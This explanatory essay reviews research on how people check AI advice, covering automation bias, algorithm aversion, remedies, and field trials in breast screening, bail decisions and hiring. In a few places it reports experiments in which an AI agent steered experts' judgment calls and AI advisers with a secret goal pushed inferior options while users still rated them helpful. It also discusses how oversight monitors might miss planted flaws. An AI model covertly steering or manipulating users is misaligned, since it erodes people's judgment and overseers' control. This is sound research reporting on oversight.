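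Skill can even be a disadvantage. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026), the science writer Tim Requarth describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who worked with and without an older kind of computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the aid. Perhaps they assumed a faint shadow was harmless when the computer hadn't marked it, which would be an omission error.

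Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with a model's advice. Those who received sound advice scored 85% on average, compared with 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that included advice on judging its output critically.

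These results seem to conflict with the knee MRI data and the kidney trial, in which doctors rarely abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Timing may explain part of the difference. The doctors in the knee study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw the AI's suggestion as they read the image. People may look mainly for reasons to keep the answer they start from, whether it is the AI's or their own.

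### Aversion and appreciation

People can also trust a machine too little, especially after watching it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked volunteers to bet on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person. In several experiments, the forecasts used application data to predict how well business students would do. Some volunteers first saw the model's forecasts and learned how accurate they were. The model was more accurate than the people, but these volunteers were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't seen its forecasts, even if they had also seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

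*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, seemed to find the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. Everyone received the same number as advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had.

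Differences in what the experiments compared explain much of the conflict. Logg's volunteers had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst's experiments, volunteers who had not watched the model perform were also more willing to bet on it than those who had. Logg and her colleagues compared an algorithm with other people's advice, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the volunteer's own estimate. National security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

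How much users trust an AI may therefore depend more on how visible its errors are than on how many it makes. Users could stop trusting a program that occasionally makes an obvious mistake, even if its advice would help them on hard cases, and could keep trusting one indefinitely if its errors all look plausible.

Giving people a little control over an algorithm's forecasts can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some people adjust a model's forecasts slightly. About three-quarters of them chose to use the model, compared with about a third of people who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. Their forecasts also improved, because the model was more accurate than they were and the limit on adjustments kept them from making its forecasts much worse.

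### Teachers and deliberately wrong marks

Most advice experiments involve uncertain answers, so it can be unclear whether someone missed an error or reasonably disagreed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of that uncertainty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. The exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The fair mark was 8 if four answers were correct and 2 if only one was.

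Each teacher saw one marked exercise and was randomly told that the mark came from a colleague or an AI. They then gave the mark they thought the student deserved. The researchers measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
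| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When teachers thought an overly harsh mark came from an AI, they left a larger gap. The paper reports a 22% increase, based on the adjusted difference. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label had no clear effect, although the interval is wide enough to include one as large as the effect for harsh marks.

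The teachers' performance when they were told the suggested mark came from a colleague is at least as worrying. The suggested mark was wrong by 3 points, and the teachers' own marks were still wrong by 1.38 points on average, although they had the correct answers in front of them. The suggestion probably pulled their marks towards it, but none of the four groups marked the exercise without one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the error it caused.

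The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. A school might choose people from the first three groups to supervise an AI. However, the differences between groups are uncertain because some of their confidence intervals overlap.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. Their evidence for this explanation is weak, and less convincing than their evidence that a label can change what experts correct. They asked teachers for their opinions of the marker only after the teachers had given their marks, and they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations.

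The checklist also made the task easier than ordinary marking. Tired teachers with a pile of essays have less guidance, which might make them rely more on the AI or prompt them to think for themselves. The teachers in the experiment had little reason to be careful, since no real student was affected and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### When neither answer is wrong

Many expert decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. For example, a researcher may have two reasonable ways to measure the same thing, and the choice can change the conclusion. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced analysts to work with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to find out who makes such choices. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026), questioned the usual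 assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand their work to an agent.

The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advice service for its members. They had data on the farms, and the cooperative wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. They had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data. Each choice had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, without the analyst's knowledge. The agent made the best honest case for that option and had instructions to drop it if the evidence went against it.

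The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts whose agent favoured a given option were 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than analysts in the comparison group, whose agents favoured the alternative. Agreement with the agent ranged from 81% to 92% across the four choices, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

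Analysts who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax. So the agent's influence was not limited to people who had no opinion. But it had an easier task than an AI giving wrong advice, because both options were reasonable and the analysts may have found its arguments convincing.

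The agent also had a preference about the final recommendation, but this had less influence. Of the analysts whose agents favoured expansion, 54% recommended it, compared with 36% of the rest. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this p-value comes from a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one.

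The agent's influence on the earlier choices mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore independently compare the final estimate with the cooperative's target and still make the recommendation that the agent's preferences had led to. A manager who checked only that the recommendation matched the estimate would not detect this influence.

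Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced analysts who felt the recommendation was their own about as much as those who gave the agent more credit. Asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds is therefore a poor way to find out how much an AI influenced them.

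*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the 86% figure as a reason to doubt that human authorisation guarantees a human decision. The report, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is about AI companies that let agents do more and more of the companies' research. The experiment supports that doubt, but it does not show that people in ordinary work would follow an agent 86% of the time. The experimenters strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect, and they tested only one task. They also had no comparison group working with an equally persuasive human colleague, so the study can't show that AI has a special power to persuade.

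It also does not show that the analysts would have done better alone. Eleven others chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Mediafax notes that the eleven were less experienced on average, so the comparison is unfair to unaided work. But the agent may have improved the technical quality of the analysis while taking over many of the analysts' judgment calls. An organisation that measured only errors would not notice this transfer of real authority.

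People can find an AI adviser helpful even when it steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had a secret goal of promoting an inferior option, and these advisers raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful.

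### Which remedies improve decisions

A remedy for poor checking has to help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A warning that makes the reviewer more suspicious of everything might lower both figures by ten percentage points. The reviewer would then correct two more errors but overturn eight more right answers, so the decisions would get worse even though the reviewer agreed with the AI less often, as intended.

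General warnings may not reduce the AI's influence. Requarth describes a 2026 experiment in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes shifted towards the suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented this. Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably protect people either. In a study that used questions from a US law school admission test, people with greater AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

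Showing people an AI's explanations has had mixed effects on how well they check its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. People who saw them became more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the maze-solving experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), explanations made people less likely to accept a simulated AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. A highlighted route lets someone see whether it crosses a wall, but a fluent paragraph in favour of a diagnosis may only make the diagnosis sound better.

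Showing people the AI's confidence can also change their behaviour without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone had a high income. When people saw the AI's confidence, they sensibly followed the AI more often when its confidence was higher. But their decisions were no more accurate overall, because they knew too little to do better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure.

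Asking people to judge first has helped them check an AI's suggestions in some experiments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or request it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions under these arrangements than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they liked the most effective arrangements least, and mainly those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited.

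*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found that those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first therefore seems most useful when a reviewer is good at the task and tends to follow the AI too readily. It could do harm when the AI is much better than the reviewer, as in the kidney trial, where doctors already rejected too much good advice.

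IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the Anthropic study suggests agents should ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for both sides. The experiment tested neither idea. Its results suggest that asking first would not be enough, because analysts who already had a view often gave it up. Presenting both sides addresses the problem more directly, because the analysts heard a prepared case for only one option.

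If people check an AI's answers carelessly because they have little to gain, paying them for accuracy should help. It did make people less likely to follow wrong answers in the maze experiments. But rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones barely helped in a July 2026 study by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, as described by TecnoAndroid. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When they were given deliberately wrong hints from an AI, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Trying harder can help people check a maze answer by tracing the route, but it may not help them check a hint about an obscure question they don't know the answer to.

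Practice with feedback has better support, although Berger and colleagues could not establish in their re-analysis that it produces complementarity. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer targets when they became rare again. The sessions mainly made people more willing to report a target, not better at seeing one, so they also lead to more false alarms. Fewer misses usually justify the extra false alarms in baggage screening, but may not when people review a very accurate AI, because false alarms then spoil correct decisions.

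People can also check a machine more after seeing it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with a computer that diagnosed faults. During training, half of them saw the computer make some wrong diagnoses, and the others only heard that it could be wrong. Those who had seen errors later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of them. Because the experiment was so small, it is better evidence about how carefully people check than about how many errors they catch.

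Organisations could keep giving reviewers this experience by planting errors in real work, then removing any that reviewers miss before those errors take effect. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure how many planted flaws get past both their automated monitors and their staff, and how many flawed proposals from AI agents their managers reject. US airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and medical laboratories have to process samples whose contents the assessors know. These precedents show that such tests are practical, but not that they improve decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people who suspect a test may perform better than usual. They also say that nobody has published such a test of the people who review alerts from AI companies' monitors.

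Planted errors could make checking more worthwhile. In the earlier example, where reviewers were paid only for correct decisions and the AI erred in 1% of cases, careful checking was worth the effort only if they earned at least $250 per correct decision. If the employer plants enough errors to make 10% of the outputs wrong, checking is ten times as likely to affect a reviewer's pay, so $25 is enough. But reviewers will learn to find only the planted errors unless these resemble real ones.

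This method also requires an error to plant. It would not have detected the influence of Anthropic's agent, because the analysts were choosing between two defensible options. An organisation could test for that influence by copying the experiment. It would randomly assign which reasonable option the AI argues for on a sample of decisions, and measure how often its staff choose the other one.

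## Field trials in clinics, courts and hiring

A field trial tests a human-AI arrangement on real patients, defendants or job applicants. Researchers randomly choose which cases involve the AI, so the AI is the most likely reason for any later difference in outcomes. In large trials in Swedish breast screening, a Wisconsin court and customer service hiring in the Philippines, people made the final decisions. The AI chose how many radiologists read each scan in Sweden, scored defendants' risk in Wisconsin and interviewed applicants in the Philippines.

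### One radiologist or two

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Two radiologists usually read every mammogram, but in the trial only those with high scores went to two, while those with low or intermediate scores went to one, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists still decided whether to recall each woman, but the AI alone determined whether a second radiologist read her images.

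Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. If removing the second reader made screening worse, more of these cancers should appear.

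| Result | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that the AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That is about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

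The difference in interval cancers, about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Screening with AI and far fewer readings was therefore not much worse on this measure and may have been better. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger ones (38 against 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

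Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undetected for at least two years or until the next screening round. Finding them early may have saved some women from harsher treatment later, but other women may have been harmed by treatment for cancers that would never have troubled them. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small tumour could be a dangerous one caught early or one that would have stayed small. Sensitivity cannot distinguish the two, because detecting either kind raises it. The number of cancers found at later screening rounds would help to distinguish them, as would deaths eventually.

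MASAI changed two things at once, the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. The result supports dropping the second radiologist's reading of low-risk mammograms, but it is only indirect evidence about Vara's system, which drops the first radiologist's reading as well.

AI can also add to human review instead of replacing it. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study described in *AI software as a third reader*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This three-way reading did better than the conventional method. It keeps the AI's opinion independent but doesn't reduce the number of readings radiologists must do.

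*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports the first results from ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in which researchers used an AI to choose which women to offer an extra scan. They approached women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned those who joined the trial to have an MRI or not. Because every woman in the trial had a high AI score, the random assignment tests the value of the scan for women the AI picks, not whether the AI picks better than a doctor would. The main outcome, the number of advanced cancers over 27 months, was not yet available when these results were published.

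### Why dividing cases can work better than giving advice

Giving radiologists an accurate AI's predictions does not necessarily make them more accurate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. The 324 cases came from old hospital records, so no patient's care depended on the answers, but the radiologists worked remotely on an interface like the one they normally use. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers randomised the order of these conditions, and some radiologists read the same patients under all four, at least two weeks apart.

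The study used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. It scored 0.85, meaning that for a random pair of patients, one with an abnormality and one without, it gave the patient with the abnormality a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's own would have scored 0.88.

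The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they had the AI's predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average no closer to the experts', and they took about 4% longer. Having the clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their average distance from the experts' answer by 4%. The radiologists had seen evidence of the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed considered it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no clear difference.

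The average combines opposite effects. The AI's advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence of the same strength would deserve. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although much of it came from the X-ray they had just examined.

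Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20%, and then the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% base rate, the AI's report looks like new evidence for the condition, and a radiologist who gives that evidence a quarter of its full weight moves to about 26%. But if the AI based its figure on the same shadow, its report adds no evidence, and the radiologist should have stayed at 20%.

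Underweighting the AI's advice would not by itself make the advice harmful, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist too far or the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' estimates by how ignoring the overlap should affect them, then measured the actual effect of the AI's advice. The distance from the experts' answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.22.

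| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of estimates | Measured change in distance from the experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

Weighted by their shares, these gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

Dividing the cases avoids the problem because nobody has to combine two overlapping opinions. It only requires knowing, from past cases, whether the AI or the human tends to be more accurate at each level of the AI's confidence. This is the formal deferral rule, guided by the AI's own prediction. In an invented example that follows the experiment's pattern, the AI is confident about 50 of 100 X-rays and unsure about the other 50.

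| Who decides | Right on the 50 confident cases | Right on the 50 unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 49 | 35 | 84 |
| Radiologist alone | 44 | 38 | 82 |
| Radiologist with AI advice | 46 | 36 | 82 |
| AI on confident cases, radiologist alone on the rest | 49 | 38 | 87 |

AI advice improves the radiologist's decisions on confident cases but worsens as many on unsure ones. Dividing the cases between the radiologist and the AI gives the best figure in each column. But it still misses a possible gain, because a radiologist who could weigh the AI's evidence correctly would do better on many of the unsure cases than either does alone.

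Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one abnormality, airspace opacity, assuming a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost of a miss grows, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of the $10 radiologist cost per patient. They conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly decide separate cases rather than work together on the same ones.

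This is a calculation from the experiment's data, and nobody in the experiment worked under such a division. Radiologists who know that the AI has handled the easy cases may read the others differently, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation also deals with one abnormality at a time. An AI can have high confidence that a chest X-ray shows no opacity but low confidence in its assessment of the heart, so a radiologist still has to look at the image. The AI dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray. A current system that also read the clinical history would probably handle more of the cases, because the history was the radiologists' main advantage.

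MASAI's success does not show that dividing the work between AI and radiologists works better with live patients than giving radiologists AI advice, since its radiologists got both. The AI's marks may have been more useful than the percentages in the chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists can look again at a marked spot and judge it for themselves, but they have no way to check a figure of 30%.

### A risk score for a Wisconsin court

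In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court officer called a commissioner sees people soon after their arrest and decides whether to release them on a signature or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a formula that uses age, criminal history and the current charge to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation that the commissioner need not follow. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received the PSA results for a randomly chosen half of hearings.

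Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarise the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for instance, they released 45% on a signature when they had the PSA and 58% when they did not. There was no clear difference in arrests for a new crime before the case ended (28% with the PSA, 27% without), missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

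Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call best guesses. One is that the scores separated risky people from safe ones poorly, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have improved outcomes much.

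The county announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), that all eligible defendants in custody would get a PSA from January 2020, before the trial's two-year follow-up had finished. The review *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions in other courts too.

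### The outcomes nobody sees

Comparing the judge's accuracy with the score's is harder than comparing crime rates. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Researchers can observe only the first kind of error, because nobody sees what the second person would have done if released without bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also makes it misleading to test a score only on people whom judges released, since judges may have held the riskiest people for reasons that are not in the records, such as how they behaved in court.

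Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial gets round part of the problem. Let T be the number of people in a group who would commit a crime if the judge released everyone. Let B be the number who have to pay bail and F the number who commit a crime after release. The other T − F would-be offenders must be among those with bail, so B − (T − F) people got bail unnecessarily. Adding the F mistaken releases gives

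errors = B + 2F − T.

The number of people who would commit a crime if released, T, is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial when chance decides which cases come with a score. Judges make an error when they release someone who commits a crime or set bail for someone who would not have committed one. The number of errors is therefore the number of people given bail, plus twice the number of released people who commit a crime, minus T, and T cancels when one half is subtracted from the other. Suppose that judges without the score set bail for 250 of 1,000 people, and 150 of those they release commit a crime. Judges with the score set bail for 260 of another 1,000 people, and 145 of those they release commit a crime. The difference in errors is 10 − 2 × 5 = 0, so the score has not changed the number of errors, whatever T is.

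Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The data were interim, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of the method. The score did not make judges measurably more accurate. It raised their agreement with its recommendations from 70% to 76%, according to the longer 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Judges demanded bail about as often with the score (243 of 948 cases) as without it (238 of 943).

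The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its accuracy. In the 943 cases without a score, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula would have recommended bail, and their behaviour is known. The judge demanded bail from 89 people for whom the formula would have recommended release. If all 89 would have committed crimes, the judge was right about all of them, and if none would have, the formula was right. The range runs between these two extremes, and data from the other half of the trial narrow it.

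Even so, the score alone was clearly harsher than the judges and would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. Its total error rate for new crime was clearly higher than the judges' only among non-white defendants, although race was not one of its inputs. Which system is better depends on how bad each error is. If one unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a crime, the judge alone is clearly preferable. Below that ratio the data do not settle the question, and the score alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

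| Decision-maker | Accuracy compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Judge with score | No measurable difference |
| Score alone | More unnecessary bail; no clear difference in mistaken releases |
| Llama 3 alone | More unnecessary bail; no clear difference in mistaken releases |

The test in the last row is the closest any of these trials comes to having a language model make a consequential decision. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the information that goes into the PSA and asked it to choose bail or release in each case. These were past cases, so its answers did not affect any defendant's freedom. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges, but its harshness depended partly on its instructions. Telling it to demand bail less often would have reduced unnecessary bail and increased mistaken releases. The test is weak evidence about what a current model could do with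 the full file, because it used one instruction, one old model and only a dozen facts about each person.

The comparison also defines a correct decision narrowly. It counts bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime on release, whether or not bail prevented the crime. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail usually would not have prevented it.

### Interviews by AI, decisions by people

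In hiring, an AI improved results by gathering the information that people used to make decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

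The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. These figures compare all applicants in each group, including those who never got an offer. Since starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same proportion, new employees in both groups were about equally likely to stay 30 days.

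More offers could simply mean that recruiters lowered their standards. The unchanged rate of early departures counts against that explanation, but a month is too short to show whether the new employees were good at the work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* attributes the improvement to the AI's skill at drawing out information relevant to hiring. A recruiter with formal authority over every hire still depends on what the interviewer asked.

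Nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice picked the AI interviewer over a human, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. But applicants found the AI less natural, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human ones, which offset part of the time the AI saved.

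A smaller experiment also found that AI interviews can help recruiters, though its estimate is imprecise. In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters drew up shortlists using either CVs alone or CVs and a report on an interview conducted by AI. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which method had been used to select them. Among candidates chosen with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen from CVs alone. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The comparison group had no interview at the shortlisting stage, so the result is stronger evidence for interviewing candidates early than for having AI conduct the interviews.

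The recruiters with the report chose people with weaker CVs but stronger skills, so the report gave them information that was missing from the CV. This may explain why AI helped recruiters more than it helped the chest radiologists or the Dane County judges. The interviews produced new evidence, while the X-ray predictions and the risk score mostly reinterpreted an image or a criminal record that the person deciding could already examine. The clinical history fits this explanation, since it was new to the radiologists and improved their readings.

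None of this shows that an AI could take over the hiring decision. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) emphasises that recruiters kept authority over hiring decisions throughout Jabarian and Henkel's experiment. It adds that candidates care who is visibly responsible for a consequential decision. That is a reason for people to review such decisions properly, but it is not evidence that human review makes them fairer or more accurate.

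### Rare disasters and lost skills

Even very large trials reveal little about rare disasters. If a particular catastrophic failure never occurred among the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,700 at the usual 95% confidence level. In a programme that screens a million women a year, that would mean more than 50 cases. The Dane County data have the same weakness. Only about 5% of the 1,891 cases involved a new violent crime, so the data would not have shown a small effect of the score on the number of killings.

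That calculation assumes that failures occur independently. But a single fault could cause many failures, for example if a software update made an AI misread every scan from one type of machine. For estimating the risk of such faults, a trial of one program in one screening system is closer to one observation than to 53,043.

Skills take longer to fade than most trials last. MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months. Many of its radiologists must have learned their skills before AI was common, just as the first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described had learned theirs before automation. To measure any loss, researchers would have to take the AI away after several years and compare its users with radiologists who had always worked without it. They would also need to test new radiologists who had trained with AI from the start.

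People outside the organisation adapt too. The applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment had little time to learn what the AI interviewer rewarded. Once thousands of candidates have practised with similar systems, employers may learn less from a good interview, and the gain in hiring could shrink.

Because outcomes take years to measure, trial results also usually apply to an old version of the system. The women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, but researchers needed two more years to count interval cancers, and the results appeared in January 2026. A hospital that buys the latest version is therefore buying software that the trial did not test. The hospital could check whether the new scores are more accurate by running the software on stored mammograms from women whose later health is known, but it would need another trial to learn how radiologists respond to those scores.

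## What records of AI in everyday use show

Outside field trials, people or their employers decide whether to work with an AI. Records of this use can cover far more people than a trial, but they are prone to *selection effects*, differences between groups that come from who ended up in each. For example, programmers who find a coding agent unreliable may give it up, so those who still use it after hundreds of sessions are mostly people for whom it has worked well. Their trust is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer should trust it.

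### From approving each step to watching

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks for approval before each action, such as changing a file or running a command. Users can switch to full automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from the user's message until the agent stops.

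Anthropic thinks experienced users move from being in the loop, where they approve each step, to being on the loop, where they watch and step in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if people paid no more attention than before. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but someone who has switched off approval requests can stop it only by interrupting.

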